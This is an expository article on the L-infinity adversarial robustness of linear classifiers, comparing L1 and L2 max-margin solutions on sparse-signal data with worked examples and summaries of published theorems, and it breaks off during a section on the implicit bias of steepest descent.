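# Sparse-signal data and the L-infinity robustness of L1 and L2 max-margin classifiers

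## Margins, norms and the L-infinity radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. Each input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the pixel values of a photograph or the activity levels of several thousand genes in a tissue sample. The classifier has one weight for each number. It predicts class +1 when the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is positive and class −1 when it is negative. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, two standard machine learning methods, both produce classifiers of this form.

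A classifier's robustness at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that flips the prediction. Much of the research on images measures this size with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. For a linear classifier and a correctly classified input, the robustness is exactly the absolute value of the weighted sum divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Thousands of small weights can add up to a large divisor, so a classifier that relies slightly on every coordinate can be much more fragile than one that relies on a few.

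The L2 max-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine, has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of its weight vector. The L1 max-margin classifier has the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Both label the training data without error, but their L-infinity robustness can differ by a large factor on sparse-signal data, where one or a few coordinates carry most of the information about the label. On other data the difference is smaller or disappears.

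### Separable data, norms and small changes to an image

A training set consists of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ that is either +1 or −1. The margin of a weight vector w at example i is yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Training data are separable if some w has a positive margin at every example. Data with more coordinates than examples are almost always separable, because if the inputs are linearly independent, some w satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i. Infinitely many other weight vectors then separate the data too.

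The classifier has no offset term, so the boundary between the classes passes through the origin. An input x with label −1 then constrains the weights in the same way as −x with label +1. The small examples below therefore list only points with label +1.

Three norms measure the size of a vector v. The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm ‖v‖₂ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries. For v = (3, −2, 1), these norms are 6, about 3.74, and 3.

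An L-infinity perturbation of size ε is a vector δ, added to the input, whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses ε = 8/255 in its image experiments, so each colour value can change by at most eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The result looks like faint noise to a viewer, but if colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 change by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.74, compared with 1 for changing a single colour value from 0 to 1.

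So a bound on the L-infinity norm allows small changes to many coordinates at once but no large change to any single coordinate. Faghri and colleagues cite work arguing that none of the usual norms matches what people notice in a picture, and they treat robustness in such norms as a first step.

### The worst perturbation, step by step

Suppose w classifies x correctly, so that y(w·x) > 0, and an attacker replaces x by x + δ. The new margin is

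y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y w₁δ₁ + y w₂δ₂ + … + y w_d δ_d.

The attacker wants this number to be as low as possible. Each term on the right contains only one entry of δ, and the limit |δⱼ| ≤ ε applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can deal with the coordinates one at a time. The lowest possible value of y wⱼδⱼ is −ε|wⱼ|, and the choice δⱼ = −εy·sign(wⱼ) achieves it. (If wⱼ is zero the coordinate has no effect, and it makes no difference what the attacker does there.) In vector form the worst perturbation is δ = −εy·sign(w). Adding up the terms gives the lowest margin the attacker can reach:

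y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

This stays positive as long as ε is smaller than y(w·x)/‖w‖₁. The L-infinity radius at x, which is the largest ε such that no smaller perturbation changes the prediction, is therefore

y(w·x) / ‖w‖₁.

The radius for a whole dataset is the smallest of these values over its points. Faghri and colleagues credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in a 2014 paper on adversarial examples, with observing that the most damaging L-infinity perturbation of a linear model is ε times the sign of the gradient with respect to the input. That gradient is w, up to a sign set by the label.

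For example, let w = (3, −2, 1) and x = (1, 0.5, 0.4), with label +1. The margin is 3 − 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 and the L1 norm of w is 6, so the radius is 2.4/6 = 0.4. The worst perturbation of that size is (−0.4, +0.4, −0.4). It moves the input to (0.6, 0.9, 0), which is on the boundary because the weighted sum is 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = 0. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can only reduce the margin to 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, so the prediction doesn't change, but ε = 0.5 is enough to reduce the margin to −0.6 and flip the prediction.

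Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the margin to 24 and the L1 norm to 60, so the radius is still 0.4. Rescaling w by any positive factor leaves every prediction and every radius unchanged, because both depend only on the direction of w. A raw margin therefore doesn't measure robustness until it is divided by a norm of w.

### Other norms and the distance to a plane

The proof used the L-infinity norm only in the step where the attacker picks the best δ within the limit. For a general norm ‖·‖, the most an attacker can lower the margin per unit of perturbation is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. This maximum is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The same argument then gives a lowest margin of y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\* and a radius of y(w·x)/‖w‖\*.

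The L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. In the example above, the three limits on the attacker give three different radii and three different attacks.

| Norm that limits the perturbation | Dual norm of w = (3, −2, 1) | Radius at x = (1, 0.5, 0.4) | A perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 6 (L1 norm) | 0.4 | (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4) |
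| L2 | 3.74 (L2 norm) | 0.64 | (−0.51, 0.34, −0.17) |
| L1 | 3 (L-infinity norm) | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0, 0) |

An attacker with an L1 budget changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. An attacker with an L2 budget moves straight towards the boundary by changing each coordinate in proportion to its weight. An attacker with an L-infinity budget changes every coordinate by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its weight. Small weights therefore matter much more in the L-infinity case. For example, a thousand weights of 0.01 add 10 to the L1 norm of w but only 0.1 to its squared Euclidean length.

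The radius is the distance from x to the plane w·x = 0, measured in the attacker's norm. For a general plane w·x = γ, this distance is |w·x − γ| divided by the dual norm of w. According to *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (Audet, Hansen and colleagues, 2004), Olvi Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use this formula explicitly to separate two classes, although others had derived it in different settings; the paper cites a 1997 article by Melachrinoudis. Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* appeared as a University of Wisconsin–Madison technical report in 1997 and in *Operations Research Letters* in 1999. The report worked from an explicit formula for the projection of a point on a plane in any norm.

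Mangasarian used the formula to find the plane that minimizes the total distance to the misclassified points, not the plane with the maximum margin. Minimizing that distance makes sense when the two classes overlap. On separable data, every separator has a total distance of zero because it misclassifies no points, so the criterion does not distinguish between them.

Mangasarian's problem is also much harder to solve than the max-margin problem. The dual norm of w must equal exactly 1 to rule out the useless answer w = 0, and this restricts w to the surface of a ball, which is not a convex set. When distances are measured in the L1 norm, that surface is a cube with two flat faces per coordinate, and it is enough to solve one linear program for each face. For every other p-norm, including L-infinity, Mangasarian showed that a related decision problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method is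 known. The max-margin problem on separable data avoids this difficulty because it can use the convex constraint that the dual norm is at most 1. Scaling up w increases a positive margin, so the solution still has a dual norm of exactly 1.

Everything so far assumes that the classifier is linear. In a neural network with a curved response, the effect of δ also depends on x. Faghri and colleagues give a local version for functions that are exactly linear in a small region around each training point. The gradient at the point replaces w, and the formula holds for perturbations that stay inside the region. If the function bends within that distance, it can have a small gradient at the data point but drop sharply slightly farther out, in which case the quotient overstates the robustness.

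### Three problems with the same solution

One can now ask which linear classifier has the largest radius on a given separable training set. Three problems that look different turn out to have the same answer, for any norm that limits the attacker:

- The maximally robust classifier is the w that still classifies every training point correctly under the largest possible ε.
- The maximum-margin classifier is the w, among those with ‖w‖\* ≤ 1, whose smallest margin y(w·x) over the training points is largest.
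- The minimum-norm classifier is the w with the smallest ‖w‖\*, among those whose margin is at least 1 at every training point.

By the dual-norm formula, the radius of w on the training set is its smallest margin divided by ‖w‖\*. Rescaling w does not change this quotient, so we can choose any scale. If we set ‖w‖\* = 1, the quotient is the smallest margin, and maximizing it is the maximum-margin problem. If we instead scale w so that its smallest margin is 1, the quotient is 1/‖w‖\*, and maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖\*, which is the minimum-norm problem. The best achievable radius is therefore 1 divided by the minimum norm.

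For an L-infinity attacker the dual norm is the L1 norm, so the L1 max-margin classifier has the largest L-infinity radius on the training data that any linear classifier can have. The support vector machine is the corresponding answer for a Euclidean attacker. (Gradient descent and coordinate descent, run without any attacker in mind, approach different members of this family.)

We now choose the weights for the same single training point, x = (1, 0.5, 0.4). To reach a margin of 1 with the smallest L1 norm, we put all the weight on the largest coordinate. This gives w = (1, 0, 0), which has an L1 norm of 1 and therefore an L-infinity radius of 1. The minimum-L2-norm solution is proportional to x, roughly (0.71, 0.35, 0.28). Its L1 norm is about 1.35 and its L-infinity radius about 0.74. Putting weight on the two smaller coordinates reduces the L2 norm, but it also lets an L-infinity attacker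 reduce the margin by perturbing them.

The L1 version is also easy to compute. If one writes each weight as a difference of two non-negative numbers and minimizes the sum of all these numbers, the problem becomes a linear program with one constraint per training example. Such a program has a solution with at most as many nonzero weights as training examples. With 50 examples and 10,000 coordinates, at least 9,950 of the weights can be zero.

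A sparse solution to the L1 max-margin problem need not be the only one. For the training point (1, 1), the weights (1, 0), the weights (0.5, 0.5) and all weights between them have an L1 norm of 1 and a margin of 1, so they are all L1 max-margin classifiers. The weights (0.5, 0.5) are also the L2 max-margin classifier, so the support vector machine loses no L-infinity robustness on this dataset. The L1 problem often yields sparse weights, but the protection against an L-infinity attacker comes from a small L1 norm at a given margin.

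Faghri and colleagues prove the equivalence for general norms and credit it to chapter 12 of *Robust Optimization*, a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. The book is about errors in data, not deliberate attacks. In its framework, a solution must satisfy its constraints for every value of the data within some set around the measured values. The opening example is a linear program from a public test library, with a constraint whose coefficients are probably accurate to three or four digits. If the coefficients are off by 0.1 per cent in the least favourable way, the supposedly optimal solution violates the constraint by as much as 450 per cent of its right-hand side. L-infinity fragility arises in the same way, from many small errors that all push a weighted sum in the same direction.

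For classification, Ben-Tal and colleagues derive the minimum-norm problem in a more general setting, where the errors in different training points may share a common budget. Under mild symmetry conditions, the maximally robust classifier is the same with or without the shared budget. The classifier must label every training point correctly, so the worst case puts the whole budget on a single point, and spreading it over more points does less to each. The size of the budget the classifier can withstand may still depend on how one adds up the errors.

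The data must be linearly separable. Otherwise, no w satisfies the constraints of the minimum-norm problem, and no linear classifier withstands even an arbitrarily small ε at every point. The equivalence also holds for classifiers that predict the sign of w·x + b, with b left out of the norm because perturbing the input does not change it. Some treatments instead append a constant coordinate to every input and treat b as another weight. This is convenient, but it includes |b| in the L1 norm, as though the attacker could also perturb the constant, and can produce a slightly different classifier.

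### How large the gap can be

The support vector machine cannot be arbitrarily worse than the L1 max-margin classifier on the training data. The limit comes from comparing two norms of the same vector:

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

The left inequality holds because squaring |w₁| + … + |w_d| gives the sum of the squares wⱼ² plus nonnegative cross terms. The right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the vector of absolute values and a vector of d ones. The L1 and L2 norms are equal when a vector has a single nonzero entry, and the L1 norm is √d times the L2 norm when all entries have the same absolute value.

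Write u for the L1 max-margin classifier, v for the L2 max-margin classifier, and m(w) for the smallest margin of w on the training set. Then

m(v)/‖v‖₁ ≥ m(v)/(√d ‖v‖₂) ≥ m(u)/(√d ‖u‖₂) ≥ m(u)/(√d ‖u‖₁).

The first step uses the right-hand norm inequality for v. The middle step holds because v, by definition, has the largest ratio of smallest margin to L2 norm. The last step uses the left-hand norm inequality for u. The left end of the chain is the L-infinity radius of the L2 max-margin classifier, and the right end is the radius of the L1 max-margin classifier divided by √d. So the training radius of the L2 max-margin classifier (the support vector machine) is at least 1/√d times the best possible one. The best possible radius is therefore at most about 55 times the support vector machine's with 3,072 coordinates, and at most 100 times with 10,000.

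The chain is loose by roughly a factor of two, because its steps cannot all be tight at once. If u and v are scaled so that both have a smallest margin of 1, then v is the shortest vector, in Euclidean length, that meets the margin constraints. So u·v must be at least ‖v‖₂², because otherwise a small step from v towards u would give a shorter vector that still meets them. Also, u·v is at most ‖u‖₁‖v‖∞. The ratio of v's radius to u's is ‖u‖₁/‖v‖₁, which is therefore at least ‖v‖₂²/(‖v‖₁‖v‖∞). By calculus, this lower bound is smallest when one entry of v is 1 + √d times as large as each of the others, where it equals 2/(1 + √d). For 10,000 coordinates, the support vector machine's radius can therefore fall short by a factor of about 50 at most. The worst-case factor still grows as √d, and data with one strong coordinate and many weak ones come close to it.

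The three-coordinate example fits. The ratio of the two radii was about 0.74, and the sharper limit for d = 3 is about 0.73.

Conversely, if the attacker has a Euclidean budget, the same norm inequalities guarantee only that the L1 max-margin classifier keeps at least 1/√d of the support vector machine's radius. Neither classifier is robust in general, but on the training points the L1 classifier is the best choice against L-infinity attacks and the support vector machine against Euclidean ones.

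The formula y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ holds at any correctly classified point, whether or not it is in the training set, but the ranking of the two classifiers and the √d limit on the gap between them apply only to the smallest radius over the training set. In a workshop paper under the same title, Faghri, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) state that their theory offers no guarantee on test data or for perturbations larger than the maximal ε.

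Both limitations matter even in two dimensions. Let the training points be (1, 0.2) and (1, 3). The L1 max-margin classifier puts all its weight on the first coordinate and has a radius of 1 at both points. The L2 max-margin classifier has weights proportional to (1, 0.2), with a radius of about 0.87 at the first point and 1.33 at the second. The L1 classifier has the larger minimum radius, as it must, but an attacker with ε = 1.2 can defeat it at both points and the L2 classifier only at the first. On new data, a classifier with an excellent training radius may also get many points wrong even without perturbation.

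## Many weakly informative coordinates, 2014 to 2018

The support vector machine's L-infinity radius falls far short of the best possible one only when its weights are spread over many coordinates that each contribute little to the margin. This happens when thousands of coordinates each carry a little information about the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same effect lets tiny changes to an image fool a classifier.

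### How small changes add up

An 8-bit image discards any difference in brightness below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that at every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear classifier may give different answers. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the weighted sum can change by as much as ε‖w‖₁, which they wrote as εmn for n weights with an average absolute value of m. For a given m, this maximum change grows with n, even though the limit on each coordinate stays at ε.

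"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) tested logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The model's error rate in distinguishing 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and people can still read the altered digits.

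Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the weighted sum w·x also grows with n. If the new coordinates resemble the old ones, the ratio of the attacker's effect to the original sum stays the same. They enlarged the MNIST images to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of coordinates by about 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Causing 99 per cent of the test digits to be misclassified required perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the original size and 31 at the larger one. Both norms correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

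The objection is correct, and the formula for the radius shows what the original argument leaves out. One can write the radius as

y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ (|wⱼ|/‖w‖₁) · y sign(wⱼ) xⱼ.

The fractions |wⱼ|/‖w‖₁ add up to 1, so the radius is a weighted average of how strongly each coordinate supports the correct label. Having fifty copies of every pixel doesn't change this average. The average falls when the extra coordinates are weaker than the existing ones and the classifier gives them a large share of the weight.

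Dense weights are harmless if every weighted coordinate is strongly informative. Tanay and Griffin gave an example using 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave roughly equal weight to all 5,000 pixels on the right and almost none to those on the left. Its boundary lies at mid-grey, so the classifier's L-infinity radius is about 0.5. No classifier can do better, because a black and a white image with the same left half are both 0.5 away from the mid-grey image between them.

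Goodfellow and colleagues extended their argument to neural networks by assuming that these behave almost linearly near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this assumption, since the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions in which the network follows different linear functions. The calculation is exact for classifiers that are linear.

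### One strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones

Let every input be y times the vector (1, η, …, η), where y = ±1 is the label, the first coordinate is the signal, and the other D coordinates are weak, with η = 1/√D. For D = 10,000, each weak coordinate equals 0.01y. All inputs impose the same constraint on w, so we only need to consider the point (1, η, …, η) with label +1.

The L2 max-margin weights for a single point are proportional to the point itself. Take v = (1, η, …, η). Then

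- the margin is 1 + Dη² = 2,
- the L2 norm is √2,
- the L1 norm is 1 + Dη = 1 + √D,

and the L-infinity radius is 2/(1 + √D), which is 0.0198 for D = 10,000. The L1 max-margin classifier puts all its weight on the largest coordinate, which is the first. Its margin and L1 norm are both 1, so its radius is 1.

Suppose the attacker uses ε = 0.02. The first coordinate drops from 1 to 0.98, and each weak coordinate drops from 0.01 to −0.01. The support vector machine's sum is now 0.98 − 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = −0.02, so the prediction flips. Most of the change comes from the weak coordinates, whose total contribution falls from +1 to −1. Random changes of the same size would almost never flip the prediction, because moving each coordinate up or down by 0.02 at random would typically change the sum by about 0.03, compared with 2.02 in the worst case.

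The support vector machine's solution is correct by its own criterion, the Euclidean radius. The weak coordinates double the margin from 1 to 2 and raise the L2 norm only from 1 to 1.41, so the radius grows by 41 per cent. They also raise the L1 norm from 1 to 101.

The radii differ by a factor of 50.5. For 10,001 coordinates, the simple √d limit on this factor is about 100. The sharper limit, (1 + √d)/2, is 50.5 to three digits, so no dataset with this many coordinates can have a noticeably larger factor.

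The support vector machine's radius depends on η, the size of the weak coordinates. For D = 10,000 and other values of η, its radius is (1 + Dη²)/(1 + Dη), while the L1 max-margin classifier's best radius remains 1.

| η | Weak coordinates' share of the margin | Weak coordinates' share of the L1 norm | L-infinity radius of the L2 max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 91% | 0.092 |
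| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.101 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 1 |

At η = 0.001, the weak coordinates add almost nothing to the margin but already reduce the radius by a factor of about eleven. The worst case is near η = 1/√D. Above this value, the weak coordinates are strong enough to withstand larger changes, and the gap closes at η = 1.

The sparse classifier's robustness does not reduce its accuracy here. The first coordinate always equals the label, so both classifiers label every input correctly, and they differ only in the norm each minimizes.

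### When there is no strong coordinate to choose

The L1 max-margin classifier has no such advantage if every coordinate is weak. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with square images of d pixels. Each image contains one line, vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1, that is brighter than the background by 1. Every pixel is also shifted up by a small constant a in class +1 and down by a in class −1.

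A person would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can only use the shift, because each pixel belongs to exactly one vertical and one horizontal line and the lines are equally bright on average. Fawzi and colleagues showed that comparing the sum of all the pixels with a threshold gives perfect accuracy for any a > 0. They also showed that no other linear classifier without errors has a larger average Euclidean distance from the images to its boundary. This distance is a√d, which is small when a is small.

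The same is true for L-infinity perturbations. The average images of the two classes differ by 2a at every pixel. The average margin of any linear classifier over both classes is therefore at most a‖w‖₁, so its smallest radius is at most a. The classifier that adds up all the pixels has a radius of exactly a. Sparse weights cannot improve on this, and only a nonlinear classifier that recognizes the direction of the line can be more robust.

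### A strong coordinate that is sometimes wrong

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, studied a case between these two. There is a strong coordinate, but it is not always right. Their model generates each example as follows:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The first coordinate x₁ equals y with probability p and −y with probability 1 − p, where p is at least 0.5.
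- The other d coordinates are independent draws from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the first coordinate alone gives 95 per cent accuracy. The sign of a single weak coordinate is correct only 51.6 per cent of the time, because its mean of 0.04 is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. The average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so the mean is four standard deviations from zero and the sign is correct 99.997 per cent of the time. The sign of the average is correct more than 99 per cent of the time whenever η is at least 3/√d.

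An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.08 can shift the mean of every weak coordinate from ηy to −ηy. The average then has the wrong sign 99.997 per cent of the time. A change of 0.08 would be very hard to notice in any single coordinate, since each normally varies by about 1. An attacker with only ε = η can move the mean to zero, which makes the average no better than chance.

The most accurate classifier for this model predicts whichever label is more probable given x. This rule is linear, with weight ln(p/(1 − p)) on x₁ and 2η on each weak coordinate. In the numerical example, these weights are 2.94 and 0.08, and the weak coordinates contribute 800 of the total L1 norm of about 803. A typical input with a correct first coordinate has a margin of about 35, which gives a radius of about 0.044. This is barely more than η, although the weight on x₁ is 37 times as large as any other.

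### Why high accuracy rules out robustness in this model

Theorem 2.1 of the paper applies to every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p) once ε is at least 2η. (Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation.)

The proof uses an attack that subtracts 2ηy from each weak coordinate and leaves x₁ alone. The weak coordinates then have the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs where x₁ agrees with the label, and B its error rate on those where x₁ disagrees. Its overall error rate on unperturbed inputs is pA + (1 − p)B.

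Now take an attacked input whose first coordinate is correct. Its first coordinate indicates y and its weak coordinates indicate −y. It is indistinguishable from an unperturbed input with label −y whose first coordinate is wrong. On such an unperturbed input, the classifier answers y with probability B. This would be an error there, but it is the right answer for the attacked input. So the classifier is correct on these attacked inputs with probability B, averaged over the two labels. By the same reasoning, it is correct with probability A on attacked inputs whose first coordinate is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

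pB + (1 − p)A ≤ [p/(1 − p)] · [pA + (1 − p)B] ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

The first inequality uses p ≥ 0.5.

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.19. The first coordinate is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and a classifier with at most 1 per cent errors can misclassify at most a fifth of these. On the other four-fifths, it must follow the weak coordinates against the first one. The attacker can make inputs with a correct first coordinate look just like inputs with a wrong one, so under attack the classifier is correct on at most a fifth of that 95 per cent, or 19 per cent of all inputs.

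A classifier with 96 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 76 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 95 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 95 per cent. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this 95 per cent limit for every ε below 1. The bound holds however the classifier was found, so more data does not change it. It gives no limit at p = 1, where x₁ is always right and a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust.

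### What the support vector machine learns

Theorem 2.1 doesn't determine which classifier a training method will choose. For this, Tsipras and colleagues analysed the soft-margin support vector machine. The normal distribution gives every weak coordinate a chance of taking any value, so no linear classifier has a positive margin on all possible inputs and the hard-margin version has no solution on the full distribution. The soft-margin version allows violations at a cost. It minimizes

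E[max(0, 1 − y(w·x))] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²,

where E is the average over the whole distribution and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first term is called the hinge loss.

Theorem 2.2 holds when the classifier minimizes the loss on the true distribution rather than a finite sample, λ is tuned so that the solution has an L2 norm of 1, η is at least 4/√d, and p is at most 0.975. Under these conditions the support vector machine has accuracy above 99 per cent, but its robust accuracy is below 1 per cent for ε ≥ 2η. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, proved the result again with robust accuracy below 0.2 per cent.

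The weak coordinates are interchangeable and the L2 penalty favours equal weights, so the solution gives them all the same weight. The proof can therefore replace them with their sum divided by √d, a single variable z with variance 1 and, for η = 4/√d, mean 4y. The prediction then depends on w₁x₁ + vz, where v is the weight on z and w₁² + v² = 1.

If v were below 1/√2, the z term would often be too small to offset a wrong x₁, which occurs with probability 1 − p, and the average hinge loss would exceed 0.016(1 − p). Putting all the weight on z gives a loss below 0.0004, which is smaller when p ≤ 0.975. So v must be at least 1/√2, and w₁ can't exceed v. The prediction then has the same sign as z unless z lies within 1 of zero, which is rare because the mean of z is four standard deviations from zero. The attacker moves this mean from 4y to −4y, which usually flips the prediction.

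Tsipras and colleagues describe the constant 0.975 as a convenience, but some condition of this kind is necessary. If p = 1, the weights (1, 0, …, 0) have norm 1 and zero hinge loss. No other weights of norm 1 have zero loss, because noise in the weak coordinates would sometimes push the margin below 1. The support vector machine would then be the sparse, robust classifier. In the exact example, its weights were dense even though the first coordinate was perfect, because the weak coordinates had no noise.

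The theorem also covers training on the worst perturbation of each input, which replaces the margin y(w·x) in the hinge loss with y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. A positive weight wᵢ on a weak coordinate adds ηwᵢ to the margin on average, but the perturbation subtracts εwᵢ, so the weight lowers the average margin when ε exceeds η. (The printed proof gives the net reduction per unit of weight as 2η − ε, but the calculation gives ε − η, and the proof by Wu and colleagues uses the correct condition.) The resulting classifier uses only x₁ and has accuracy p, with or without an attack of any size below 1. The ε used in training must be smaller than the average of yx₁, which is 2p − 1. For p = 0.95, training with ε above 0.9 would drive the first weight to zero as well.

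### The choice of norm and the limits set by the data

Training with an L1 penalty can produce the sparse classifier in the Tsipras model without any attack during training. This happens when λ‖w‖₁ replaces (λ/2)‖w‖₂² and λ is between η and 2p − 1. For each unit of weight, a small weight on a weak coordinate then lowers the average hinge loss by at most η but adds λ to the penalty, so the solution uses x₁ alone. In the exact example, too, the L2 norm leads to a fragile classifier and the L1 norm to a robust one.

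In the exact example, the L1 max-margin classifier is as accurate as the support vector machine, but in the Tsipras model with p = 0.95, the classifier that uses only x₁ loses about five percentage points of accuracy. By Theorem 2.1, no method can achieve both high accuracy and high robustness on data from this model, so the choice of norm only determines whether one gets the more accurate classifier or the more robust one.

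This conclusion assumes that the attacker can change all the weak coordinates. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who cannot change k of them. The average of those k coordinates is then a second robust signal, and its sign is right more than 99 per cent of the time if k is at least 9/η². Both accuracy and robust accuracy can then be close to 99 per cent. The restriction on the attacker is mild if η is large, since 36 protected coordinates are enough for η = 0.5, but η = 0.04 requires protecting 5,625 of the 10,000.

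The trade-off is also not a general property of data with many weak coordinates. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies a model in which all the coordinates are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. With unlimited data, a single linear classifier is both accurate and robust, but robustness takes much more data to learn than accuracy. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives the mean vector an L2 norm of √d and the noise in each coordinate a standard deviation σ of up to order d^(1/4). One example multiplied by its label is then an accurate weight vector, but a robust one requires averaging on the order of √d examples. The difference arises because the noise in a single example carries into the weights, raising their L1 norm ‖w‖₁ by a factor of roughly σ while hardly changing the margin. Averaging n examples divides the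 noise by √n, so n must be of order σ², or √d, to remove this increase.

Tsipras and colleagues tested for their trade-off in real images by training linear classifiers to distinguish 5s from 7s in MNIST, with attacks of ε = 0.2. Ordinary training gave 92.1 per cent accuracy on test images and 15.0 per cent under attack. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the training images from 98.4 to 94.1 per cent but raised accuracy under attack on the same images from 13.7 to 76.1 per cent. The reported test results for the adversarially trained classifier are 70.05 per cent without an attack and 74.65 per cent with one. These can't both be right, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the attack cannot raise accuracy. Only the training figures are therefore usable for this classifier.

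As in the model, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues add that some of the weakest correlations in a finite training set may be due to chance, in which case a classifier that relies on them is using pixels that carry no information about the label.

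## How the training algorithm selects the norm, 2018 to 2026

People can choose a norm explicitly by solving a max-margin problem or adding a penalty to the loss, but they often train classifiers without doing either. Logistic regression, for example, can minimize just the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))) over the training examples. The exponential loss, exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)), is almost the same when the margins are large and is easier to analyse.

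On separable data neither loss has a minimum, because scaling up any separator brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The loss alone therefore does not distinguish the L1 max-margin classifier from the L2 max-margin classifier or any other separator. The direction in which w grows depends on the training algorithm. This dependence is called the algorithm's implicit bias, and it can determine the L-infinity radius.

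### Gradient descent and the L2 margin

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the loss gradient from w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that w then approaches the direction of the L2 max-margin classifier on every separable dataset. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the L2 max-margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest margin is 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than log log t. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if this is small enough.

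To see why, consider the exponential loss. Each step adds to w a multiple of

Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) yᵢxᵢ.

Each example contributes the vector yᵢxᵢ to each step, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the example's margin. If two examples have margins of 10 and 15, the first factor is about 150 times the second. Doubling w doubles both margins, and the first factor becomes about 22,000 times the second. As w grows, the examples with the smallest margin supply almost all of each step, and earlier contributions become negligible relative to the length of w. In the limit, w is a combination of the examples with the smallest margin, with non-negative coefficients. This condition identifies the support vector machine's solution, and those examples are its support vectors.

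The argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that gradient descent does not reach the max-margin direction if the tail is polynomial or heavier. In their experiments, the limit stayed the same when they used momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, and when they computed each gradient from a random part of the data.

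### Steepest descent in other norms

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to steepest descent in any norm. Steepest descent moves w in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of length, with length measured in the chosen norm. The norm determines what a step looks like:

- In the L2 norm, the step is proportional to the negative gradient, so the method is gradient descent.
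- In the L1 norm, changing several weights costs as much as changing one by the total amount, so the step changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative. This is coordinate descent.
- In the L-infinity norm, changing every weight costs no more than changing one, so the step changes all weights by the same amount, each in the direction that reduces the loss. This is sign descent.

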